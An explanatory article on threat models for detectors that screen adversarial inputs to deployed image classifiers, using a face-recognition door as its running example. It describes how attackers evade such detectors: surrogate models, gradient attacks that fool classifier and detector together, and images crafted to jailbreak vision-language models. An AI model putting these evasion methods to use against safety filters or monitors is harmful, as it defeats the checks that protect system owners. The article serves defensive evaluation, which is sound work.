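# Threat models for inspectors that filter adversarial inputs to a deployed classifier

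## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and the parts of a threat model

An inspector is a component of a machine-learning system, or the party that runs it, that checks each input to a deployed classifier and tries to stop inputs crafted to cause a wrong decision. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, use the word in this sense and call the model under attack the target classifier. Inspectors exist because a deliberate change too small for a person to notice can change the label given by a neural network, the usual classifier for images. How well an inspector guards against such changes depends heavily on what one assumes about the attacker.

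Face recognition offers a simple case. Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs of all its staff and uses it to control the door of the server room, which should open for two managers and nobody else. Employees send a photograph from an app on their phones. A clerk takes a picture of his own face, shifts its pixel values slightly and sends that. Anyone looking at the picture would recognise the clerk, but the classifier labels it with a manager's name and the door opens. The clerk is the attacker. An inspector in this system would examine the photograph before the door acts on the label. It would run a detector, the algorithm that scores an input as normal or adversarial, and reject the photograph if the score came out too high. (Designs differ in what else the inspector can look at, such as the classifier's internal workings.)

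Researchers have carried out attacks like the clerk's, even without control over the pixels. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed eyeglass frames with a pattern computed from the internals of a face-recognition network. One man wearing such frames passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, and another passed as the actor Clive Owen in 16.13%. Such attacks matter beyond office doors because face verification, the narrower task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, is also used for border control, phone unlocking and mobile payments (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*).

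### Scores, loss and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour, which programmers usually rescale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The classifier turns that list into one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score. In most neural networks, a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The clerk's unaltered photograph might get 0.90 for the clerk, 0.06 for one of the managers and the remaining 0.04 split among everyone else. Sharif and colleagues mention that a designer can also set a minimum probability and treat anything below it as no match. If the server-room door had a minimum of 0.80, the clerk would need a wrong label to reach that probability, which is harder than getting it to score slightly higher than the others.

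The loss measures how badly the scores fit the right label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right label. A probability of 0.90 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.10 gives about 2.30.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters, the internal numbers (often millions of them) that determine how the network computes its scores. An attacker instead adjusts the image, usually to raise the loss, without changing the parameters. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

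Suppose an image has three pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and the gradient of the loss at that image is (2, −3, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.03 raises the loss by about 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. Darkening the second by 0.04 raises it by about 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. Doing both raises it by about 0.18, and the attacker can calculate this without trying random changes. The estimate is accurate only close to the original image, because the gradient changes as the image does, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

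### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the standard definition of an adversarial input. Given a natural input x and a measure D of the distance between two inputs, an altered input x′ is adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε. The small number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Some authors also require that the classifier label x correctly. The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not change the true label. For example, a slightly altered picture of the clerk is still a picture of the clerk.

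Most work on images uses one of two distances. Both are computed from the perturbation x′ − x, which is (0.03, −0.04, 0) in the three-pixel example.

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value, here 0.04.

Under a budget of 0.04, the attacker may use this image if the budget limits the L∞ norm but not if it limits the L2 norm, so a budget is incomplete unless its norm is stated. A less common measure, L0, counts how many values have changed, which is two in this image.

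Attackers also differ in which mistake they want the classifier to make. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C(x) is the classifier's label for x and y is the true label. An untargeted adversarial input x′ only has to achieve C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted one has to achieve C(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a label the attacker chose in advance. Papers on face recognition use different terms. *Phantom* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from face-swap software, equates targeted attacks with impersonation and untargeted ones with dodging. The clerk needs impersonation, since being mistaken for a colleague from accounts would not open the door. Someone on a watch list needs only dodging. Any wrong name will do, so Sharif and colleagues expect dodging to need smaller changes to the face.

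Real attackers need not respect norm budgets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes attacks on ID.me, a face-recognition service that several state agencies used to verify people's identities. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including by people who wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. A mask changes an image by more than a small ε allows. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attackers match real threats poorly, but defend their use because they are precise enough to study and because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That seems right, but a system that withstands tiny changes may still fail against larger ones, so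 passing a norm-bounded test is weak evidence that it is safe from an attacker in a mask.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model is the set of conditions under which someone claims a system is secure. It has three parts: the attacker's goal, possible actions, and knowledge. Here is a possible threat model for the server room.

- **Goal:** make the classifier give a photograph of the clerk the name of one particular manager.
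- **Permitted actions:** alter the clerk's own photograph after training has finished, by at most 0.03 in the L∞ norm, and send up to 20 photographs a day.
- **Knowledge:** the architecture and parameters of the classifier, and nothing about the detector.

An attacker's knowledge and permitted actions are easy to confuse. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes what the attacker can observe from what the attacker can alter. The clerk may have read the classifier's parameters on a shared drive but be unable to overwrite them. If he could overwrite them, or slip mislabelled photographs into the training data, he would not need adversarial inputs, and an inspector that checks only incoming photographs would be looking in the wrong place. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025)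 lists computational effort as a further limit. This fits most naturally under permitted actions, because an attacker who can run only ten gradient computations per image is weaker than one who can run ten thousand.

Suppose a vendor offers the company a detector that "detects 99% of attacks". The vendor tested the detector on 1,000 adversarial photographs that it had made, and the detector flagged 990 of them. To make the photographs, the vendor used an untargeted attack with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The simulated attacker knew the classifier's parameters but did not know that a detector existed.

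The clerk differs from this attacker on all three counts. He wants one manager's name, so he needs different perturbations from those in the test. He keeps each pixel within 0.03 of its original value, a tenth of the vendor's budget, which may make the changes harder to detect. He has also bought a copy of the detector from the same vendor and tries photographs against it at home until one passes. The vendor's figure would be true whether his chance of getting through was 1% or 100%.

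*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise says that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Carlini and colleagues argue that a security claim needs a threat model to be falsifiable. Without one, the claim tends to be either impossible or trivial to refute. If the vendor may decide afterwards which attackers count, it can dismiss any counterexample. If every attacker counts, the clerk can refute the claim by submitting an ordinary, unaltered photograph of the manager. A stated threat model also limits what critics can count as a refutation. If the claim covers only perturbations with an L2 norm up to 1.5, a successful attack with a larger one does not refute it, though the company may still want to know about the attack.

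The word "attacks" in the vendor's claim also needs a definition. Before measuring detection, Ko and Lim discard altered images that don't change the classifier's label, and so do Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) in *RAID*, a paper on a detector that uses a network's internal activity. Their detection rates are therefore shares of successful attacks. A tester who included failed attacks could report a higher or lower rate for the same detector.

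### Levels of access

Of the three parts of a threat model, the attacker's knowledge has the most terms. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters, which is enough to compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access cannot see the model's internals and has only its outputs or a substitute for the model. Grey-box access lies in between, and covers an attacker who knows the model's design and training procedure but not its trained parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" more broadly, to include, for instance, an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data.

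Each of these terms needs to be tied to a particular model, because a system with an inspector often contains two, the classifier and the detector. Eniser and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with perfect knowledge of the classifier. They separate static attackers, who are unaware of any detector, from adaptive attackers, who know the detector and its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues instead count knowledge of the defences as part of white-box knowledge. Readers of a paper on detection therefore cannot tell from the phrase "white-box evaluation" alone whether the attacker knew about the detector.

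An attacker who cannot see inside a model can train or obtain a surrogate model to stand in for it. The clerk might train his own face classifier on the staff portraits from the company website, use its gradients to alter a photograph, and send that photograph to the real door. The attack works if the photograph transfers, meaning that an adversarial input built against one model also fools another.

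### Detection rates, the ROC curve and AUC

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. The vendor's 99% is a true-positive rate, which is of little use without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags every photograph has a true-positive rate of 100%.

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose the door receives 10,000 photographs a month, 10 of them adversarial, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 10 adversarial photographs and about 100 normal ones, so roughly ten alarms in eleven are false.

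Most detectors output a score, and the inspector picks a threshold above which it rejects the input. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also stops more honest employees. Suppose three adversarial photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 gives a true-positive rate of 2/3 with no false positives. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three adversarial photographs at a false-positive rate of 1/3. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

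The area under this curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In the example, the adversarial photograph scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

AUC is convenient for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look more useful than it is. Suppose a detector scores the strangest 1% of normal photographs above every adversarial one, and the other 99% below every adversarial one. Its AUC is 0.99, yet at any threshold with a false-positive rate below 1%, it catches no attacks. A company that can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand normal photographs would find this detector useless, but could learn that only from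 the ROC curve or from the true-positive rate at its own threshold.

### Three image collections

Researchers test most image detectors on a few public collections of labelled pictures.

- MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten categories of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
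- ImageNet, in its usual benchmark version, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, which researchers often crop to 224 pixels on a side.

The effect of a given budget depends on the dataset. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change each of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit by up to 0.1, which allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 2.8. On an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 values, the same budget allows an L2 norm of nearly 39. MNIST digits are also almost pure black and white, so a digit stays legible after a change of 0.3 to every pixel, while the same change to a photograph of a face produces noise that any guard would notice.

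## Who the inspector is and what it can see

Inspectors differ in their position relative to the classifier, the information they receive, their training data, and the actions they may take on a suspicious input. Two inspectors protecting the same classifier may therefore catch different attacks, and an attacker has to learn different things to evade each one.

### Position and powers

An inspector can sit in front of the classifier and reject suspicious inputs before the classifier receives them. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detectors for images, describes this arrangement. In that position the inspector can use only the input, because the classifier has not yet chosen a label.

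The inspector can also work alongside the classifier. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a detector that receives copies of the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers, which are the stages between the input and the final scores. If the detector finds a perturbation, it alerts an administrator and the system withholds the classifier's decision. For example, a door with face recognition would stay shut. This need not slow the system much, since the detector takes under 4.6 milliseconds per image on a Tesla K80 graphics card. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector called Argos that cannot start until the classifier has chosen a label, and then takes about a second per image.

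An inspector that suspects an input may reject it, raise an alert while the system carries on, or pass the input to a person. The choice affects what the attacker learns. Wang and colleagues think that attackers usually know nothing about the detector, because they cannot see its results. That is plausible if the inspector only sends silent alerts. It is less plausible if the inspector rejects inputs, since a clerk whose photographs keep bouncing can guess that something is checking them. (Some inspectors, known as stateful, also compare each input with earlier ones.)

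Handing inputs to a person works only if the person can judge them. *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of how noticeable adversarial images are, reports that participants wrongly flagged 5.23%, 12.46% and 23.70% of unaltered images in three experiments. The rate was highest in the experiment where participants had no clean images for comparison. A guard at the server room would have an easier task, because he only has to see that the man in the photograph is not the manager whose name the classifier gave, which he can do without spotting a perturbation.

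### An inspector that reads explanations

The inspector that Ko and Lim describe holds the data on which the classifier was trained, and can compute gradients through the classifier. For each input it computes a saliency map, a simple kind of explanation that shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's decision. If c = C(x) is the label that the classifier gives to input x, and S_c(x) is the score for that label, the saliency map is

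φ(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x.

The map for an MNIST digit has 784 entries, one per pixel. Attackers use the same kind of gradient, but they usually compute it for the loss instead of the score.

Ko and Lim's inspector checks for unusual saliency maps, based on their idea that a perturbation too small to change how a picture looks can still change its saliency map a great deal.

1. It computes the saliency map of every training image and sorts the maps by the label that the classifier gave.
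2. For each label, it trains an autoencoder on the maps with that label. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here it squeezes 784 numbers through a layer of 64, so it learns to rebuild patterns that are common in its training maps and does badly on others.
3. When a new input x′ arrives, the inspector gets its label c from the classifier, computes the map φ(x′), and gives the map to the autoencoder for c. It flags the input if the reconstruction error is greater than t_c, the threshold for that label.

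Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 3 so that the classifier labels it 8. The inspector gives the digit's map to the autoencoder for 8s. If the error is 0.09 and the threshold for 8s is 0.05, the inspector flags the digit.

Ko and Lim leave the choice of thresholds open. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on a detector that checks whether simplifying an image changes the classifier's output, suggests choosing a threshold that no more than 5% of legitimate samples exceed. This requires no adversarial examples. However, *PASA* (2024), a paper on another detector that uses explanations, warns that the false-positive rate on new inputs is unlikely to match the designer's target.

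To test their inspector, Ko and Lim trained a small classifier on MNIST that labelled over 98% of the test digits correctly. They then attacked all 70,000 digits with three methods that follow the gradient of the loss: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step; projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several; and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. They discarded the unsuccessful attacks and compared the rest with the 10,000 normal test digits. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the ten labels.

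| Attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.9299 | 0.9583 | 0.9813 |
| PGD | 0.9723 | 0.9942 | 0.9963 |
| MIM | 0.9799 | 0.9944 | 0.9965 |

Ko and Lim treat ε = 0.1 as the standard setting for MNIST. At ε = 0.05, they report an FGSM average above 95% in the main text but 0.9299 in the appendix's detailed results.

Smaller perturbations are harder to detect, but they fool the classifier less often. At ε = 0.05, FGSM succeeded on only 5,797 of the 70,000 digits, and at ε = 0.1 on 22,649. The AUC is calculated using only these successful attacks. *Feature Squeezing* also measures detection of failed attacks, on the grounds that detecting them can give early warning that someone is trying to fool the classifier.

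Ko and Lim also report accuracy, which is harder to interpret. Their detector is 98.39% accurate against PGD at ε = 0.1, but that test set contains 55,432 adversarial digits and 10,000 normal ones, so an inspector that flagged every input would be 84.7% accurate.

The attacker in Ko and Lim's threat model has the classifier's parameters and the training and test data. Ko and Lim do not state whether the attacker knows about the inspector. The three attacks they test target only the classifier, so the results support a claim about static attackers with white-box access to the classifier. The results don't show what would happen if an attacker also tried to make the saliency map look normal.

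### Images, hidden layers and generated views

Ko and Lim's inspector needs access to the classifier's gradients, which a company that rents its classifier from a vendor may not have. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only the image. It summarizes each image in 51 numbers. Nine describe its frequencies (roughly, how much of the image is fine detail and how much is broad shapes), 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. A small conventional classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image looks adversarial. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover et al., 2026) doesn't use the deployed classifier either. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common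 space, to measure how close an image lies to a fixed set of written prompts.

A detector of this kind can sit in front of any classifier and stay in place when the company replaces the classifier. But it has to find traces of the perturbation in the image itself, and those traces fade as the perturbation shrinks. Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens on images that attackers had altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. On test sets in which half the images were adversarial, its accuracy was 98.20% when the perturbation had no limit and 86.82% when the limit was 16/255. None of the attackers in the paper's tests took FeatureLens into account.

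Hidden layers give the inspector more evidence, because a perturbation that is tiny in the image has to grow into a large difference by the time the classifier picks the wrong label. But a detector that has learned what is normal in one network's hidden layers may be useless on another's. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measured this effect by training a detector on one network, replacing that network with another that did the same task, and comparing three options across three image collections and three pairs of networks. The attacker knew both the classifier and the detector, had an L∞ budget of 8/255, and tried to fool both at once.

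- Reusing the old detector without adapting it gave an average AUC of 0.299.
- Training a new detector from scratch gave 0.840.
- Adapting the old detector to the new network, which is the method they propose, gave 0.877.

An AUC of 0.299 is worse than guessing. The detector usually rated adversarial images as more normal than normal images, which can happen when an attacker deliberately pushes the detector's score down. Adaptation recovers the loss, but the inspector must keep running the old network alongside the new one because it uses the old network's hidden layers as a reference. Adaptation also needs data, and with only 1% of the training data available, a new detector did slightly better than an adapted one (0.789 against 0.764).

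Argos relies on a conflict between the picture and the classifier's label. An adversarial picture of a "go straight" sign still looks like that sign, but the classifier might label it "go straight or turn right". Argos gives part of the picture and the label to a generative model, which redraws some of the missing rows of pixels to fit both. The redrawn picture resembles the original if the label is right, but tends to be a mixture of the two signs if the label is wrong.

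For an image 32 pixels high, Argos makes three such pictures, or views. It redraws rows 9 to 16 in the first, rows 17 to 24 in the second and rows 25 to 32 in the third, and copies everything else from the input. A fourth view combines all the redrawn rows. Argos then computes four quantities:

- the distance between the input and the combined view in the classifier's last hidden layer;
- the difference between the classifier's probabilities for the input and for the views;
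- how likely the input is according to the generative model;
- how typical the input's hidden-layer values are for its label.

Kiani and colleagues tested Argos on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught an average of 80.7% of successful attacks. That average covers five attacks by static attackers who knew the classifier and one by an adaptive attacker who also knew the detector.

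Argos is weaker when the true class and the false one look alike, as when the classifier labels a long-haired cat a dog. It also tends to flag normal images that the classifier gets wrong. Those flags count as false positives because there was no attack, though the system's owner may well want them.

### Training with and without attacks

FeatureLens and GraphRectify are supervised detectors, which learn from both normal and adversarial inputs. Ko and Lim's inspector is unsupervised, so it learns from normal inputs only.

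To train a supervised detector, the designer runs some known attacks and shows the detector the results. This assumes that future attacks will leave similar traces. Yang and colleagues provide a good test of the assumption, because they trained FeatureLens on one attack and tested it on others. One version learned from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. On DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images, it was 89.84% accurate, compared with 99.50% for a version that had learned from DAmageNet itself. (The paper also says, inconsistently, that DAmageNet served only for testing.)

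The AUC in the same test was still 0.9925, so the detector ranked nearly all the adversarial images above the normal ones, and most of the lost accuracy must have come from a misplaced threshold. An inspector would struggle to correct the threshold, since it would need examples of the new attack to know that the threshold was wrong.

Some detectors depend more than others on having adversarial examples to train on. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) compares detectors trained with such examples (supervised) and without them. Without them, the AUC of the paper's own method fell only from 0.884 to 0.873, but the AUC of two older methods fell roughly six times as much. The paper warns that supervised results can create a false sense of security, because nobody can know in advance which algorithm an attacker will use. *NeuroTrace* (2026) also warns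 that supervised detectors may generalize poorly to unseen attacks.

Unsupervised detectors avoid this dependence on known attacks, but they rely on two other assumptions. The first is that adversarial inputs will look unusual in whatever the inspector reads. An attacker who can produce an ordinary saliency map will pass Ko and Lim's inspector, however strange the attack is otherwise. The second is that normal inputs will keep resembling the training data. If half the staff buy new phones with different cameras, an unsupervised detector may start to flag their photographs.

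Ko and Lim argue that their inspector generalizes across attacks, since it performed well against FGSM, PGD and MIM without being trained on any of them. But all three attacks follow the sign of a gradient, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks that work differently. Training without attack examples may also reduce performance, since *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) finds that supervised detectors usually do better than unsupervised ones. The paper's own unsupervised detector is an exception, with the highest true-positive rate in the comparison, but it raises more false alarms than most.

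Kiani and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the defence can break any assumption it makes about the attack method, and that the only safe assumption is that the attacker wants a wrong label. Argos does not fully follow this principle, because it combines an unsupervised part with a supervised part trained on two attacks, PGD and DeepFool (which looks for the nearest point where the label changes). The combination still seems to me a sensible design principle for the inspector, because known attacks are worth learning from as long as the detector does not depend on them entirely.

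### False alarms when attacks are rare

At the server-room door, where one photograph in a thousand was adversarial, roughly ten alarms in eleven were false. The proportion of false alarms rises as attacks become rarer. Suppose an inspector with the same true-positive rate of 99% and false-positive rate of 1% checks 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. It flags 99 of the adversarial inputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,098 flags is correct.

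*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduced this argument to computer security, using a medical test with the same numbers. The result tends to surprise people because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease or attack is.

Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than raising the true-positive rate, since even a perfect true-positive rate would add only one correct flag. The table keeps the true-positive rate at 99%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold would normally miss more attacks.

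| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

Many detectors operate far from the bottom of this table. At the 5% false-positive rate that Kiani and colleagues use for Argos, an inspector would flag 49,995 normal inputs while catching about 81 attacks. Intrusion detection, an older field that looks for break-ins to computer networks, has had a similar problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, puts the false-positive rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1%.

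With a false-positive rate of 1%, automatic rejection would turn away 101 normal inputs for every attack it stopped. This is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 101 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That might be true for the server room, if a rejected manager can take another photograph, although whatever made the first one look odd, such as a cheap camera, may affect the second too. A bank probably could not justify locking 9,999 customers out of their accounts.

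Human reviewers would need about 168 hours to check the 10,098 flagged inputs at one minute each, and they would spend nearly all of that time on false alarms. Axelsson expects that such reviewers would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests two ways to make false alarms easier to tolerate. One is to use a milder response. For example, phoning a bank customer back before a large transfer justifies more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. The other is to check only the decisions that matter most. Suppose 10,000 of the million inputs are requests to enter the server room, and all 100 attacks are among them. An inspector that checked only those requests would raise 99 false alarms instead of 9,999, and half of its flags would be correct.

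These calculations also assume that the designer knows the false-positive rate, which depends on the normal inputs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that watch AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, but 38.7% of a harder set of harmless runs. An image inspector tested on sharp photographs could similarly produce more false positives on blurred ones.

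Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure even when the test data are representative. Ko and Lim had 10,000 normal digits, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.01%. A detector that raised none on 10,000 such inputs could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.03%. On the million inputs above, that rate would produce about 300 false flags alongside the 99 correct ones.

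## What the attacker may know about the data, the classifier and the inspector

An inspector's true-positive rate, unlike its false-positive rate, depends on the attacker, because an attacker who knows more about the system can choose a better perturbation. The clerk at the server-room door might know something about the company's training photographs, the classifier that identifies faces, or the inspector that checks his picture, and each would help him in a different way.

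### What each piece of knowledge allows

Five items concern the data and the classifier.

- Training samples let the attacker train a surrogate model. They also show him what normal inputs look like, which matters if the inspector learned from the same samples.
- Test samples, which played no part in training, give the attacker more inputs to alter. He can also use them to estimate how often an attack works before he risks it on the real system.
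- The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers. It provides no gradients by itself, but it lets the attacker build a surrogate with the same structure.
- The parameters, together with the architecture, provide exact gradients. The attacker can also compute the scores for any image at home, without sending anything to the door.
- Output scores show how close an altered image has come to changing the label, whereas a bare label shows only whether it has changed.

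Four more concern the inspector.

- If the attacker knows only that an inspector exists, he knows that a wrong label is no longer enough. He can respond only crudely, for example by making a smaller perturbation.
- The inspector's design tells him what evidence to fake. Against an inspector that reads saliency maps, the clerk would try to produce an ordinary map. He could also train his own copy of the detector.
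- The inspector's parameters let him compute the gradient of the detector's score, and so find the pixel changes that make an image look more normal.
- The threshold tells him how normal the image has to look.

The threshold is probably the least valuable item on the second list, because an attacker can aim for a score well inside the normal range. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacks ten published detectors, and one of its attacks searches for inputs that the detector would rate as more typical than half of the training images. To catch such inputs, an inspector would need a threshold that also rejected about half of all normal ones.

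Some inspectors also make random choices while they check an input. The strongest attacker that Kiani and colleagues consider knows all the parameters of both the classifier and the detector but cannot predict the detector's random choices.

### Perfect and limited knowledge of a single model

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) contains an early list of what an attacker may know. The paper is about classifiers that sort PDF files into malicious and legitimate ones, where the attacker wants a malicious file to pass as legitimate. The list covers the training data, the features (the numbers that represent each file), the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, and feedback such as the labels the classifier gives to files the attacker submits.

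They then define two attackers. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. The limited-knowledge attacker has the features and the type of classifier, but neither the trained model nor its training data. He has to work in stages:

1. He collects surrogate data from the same distribution as the training data. For a spam filter, this could mean gathering legitimate and spam emails from another source.
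2. If the real classifier gives feedback, he replaces the true labels with the ones it assigns, so that his surrogate can learn the classifier's mistakes as well.
3. He trains a surrogate classifier on this data.
4. He alters his file until the surrogate accepts it, and sends the result to the real system.

The classifier computes a score g(x) that is positive for files it classifies as malicious and negative for the rest. An attacker with perfect knowledge minimizes g(x), and one with limited knowledge minimizes the surrogate's score ĝ(x). Both must keep d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where x⁰ is the original file, d measures distance and d_max is the perturbation budget. Biggio and colleagues advise pushing the score well below zero, since a designer could stop a borderline file by moving the threshold slightly.

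The surrogate is a poor guide in regions where it saw little data, so an attacker who follows it there may end up with a file that fools only the surrogate. To avoid this, Biggio and colleagues have the attacker minimize a different quantity:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over the n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker holds. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how close it has to be, and λ sets the weight of the term. The attacker now uses data both to predict the classifier's decision and to imitate legitimate files. Imitation may require more changes to the file, but it would probably also help against an inspector that looks for unusual inputs, though the method was not designed for that.

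The only model in this setting is the malware classifier that the attacker wants to evade, so "perfect knowledge" has a single meaning. The term becomes ambiguous once a company puts an inspector next to its classifier.

### Three attackers defined by what they know of the detector

Carlini and Wagner resolve the ambiguity by applying the terms to the detector.

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier and does not know that there is a detector.
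- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, and tries to fool the detector and the classifier together.

(They credit Biggio and colleagues with all three, but the 2013 paper describes only perfect and limited knowledge.)

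The zero-knowledge attacker is the same as a static attacker. The other two are adaptive in the broad sense, since they know about the inspector and try to fool it. But Eniser and colleagues reserve "adaptive" for attackers who have the detector's parameters, so their scheme has no name for an attacker with limited knowledge. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) follows Carlini and Wagner's method but uses the terms "defense-unaware" and "defense-aware" for its scenarios.

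Carlini and Wagner treat the zero-knowledge, perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attacks as a sequence of tests. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeds, attackers who know more can use the same attack. If the perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker with limited knowledge should fail too. Testing limited knowledge is therefore worthwhile only for a detector that stops the zero-knowledge attack but not the perfect-knowledge one.

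This reasoning assumes that the tester has found the best attack possible with full knowledge, which is not guaranteed. One detector still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs from Carlini and Wagner's first full-knowledge attack, until they wrote a better loss function.

### Separate knowledge of the classifier and the inspector

An attacker can know everything about the classifier and nothing about the inspector, or the other way round. For example, an attacker who buys a copy of the inspector from its vendor can study it even if he has never seen the classifier's parameters.

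Standard terminology does not separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the inspector. The current taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, from the US standards institute NIST (2025), places attackers on one scale for the whole system. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system and its defences, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings the designer chooses before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Grey-box covers everything in between, including an attacker who has only data distributed like the training data. On this scale, an attacker who has the whole classifier but doesn't know that an inspector exists would presumably count as grey-box.

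Research papers use the terms differently again. A well-known paper on PGD by Madry and colleagues uses "black-box" for an attacker who trains an independent copy of the network. According to *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), this attacker has the architecture, the training data and the original training function.

The table below treats knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the inspector separately. Quotation marks show each paper's own label.

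| Knowledge of the classifier | Nothing about the inspector | The inspector's design, but not its parameters | The inspector's design and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Ko and Lim's tests; RAID, "white-box" static; Argos, "black-box"; Carlini and Wagner, zero knowledge | Carlini and Wagner, "black-box", where the detector is a separate model | RAID, "white-box" adaptive; Argos, "white-box"; Carlini and Wagner, perfect knowledge |
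| Design and training procedure, but not parameters | Madry and colleagues, "black-box" | Carlini and Wagner, "black-box", where the detector is part of the classifier | |
| Outputs at most | RAID, "black-box"; NIST, "black-box" | | |

"Black-box" appears in five of the nine cells, but papers use the term differently. RAID calls its static attacker white-box, although it has the same knowledge as Argos's "black-box" attacker. Both know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector.

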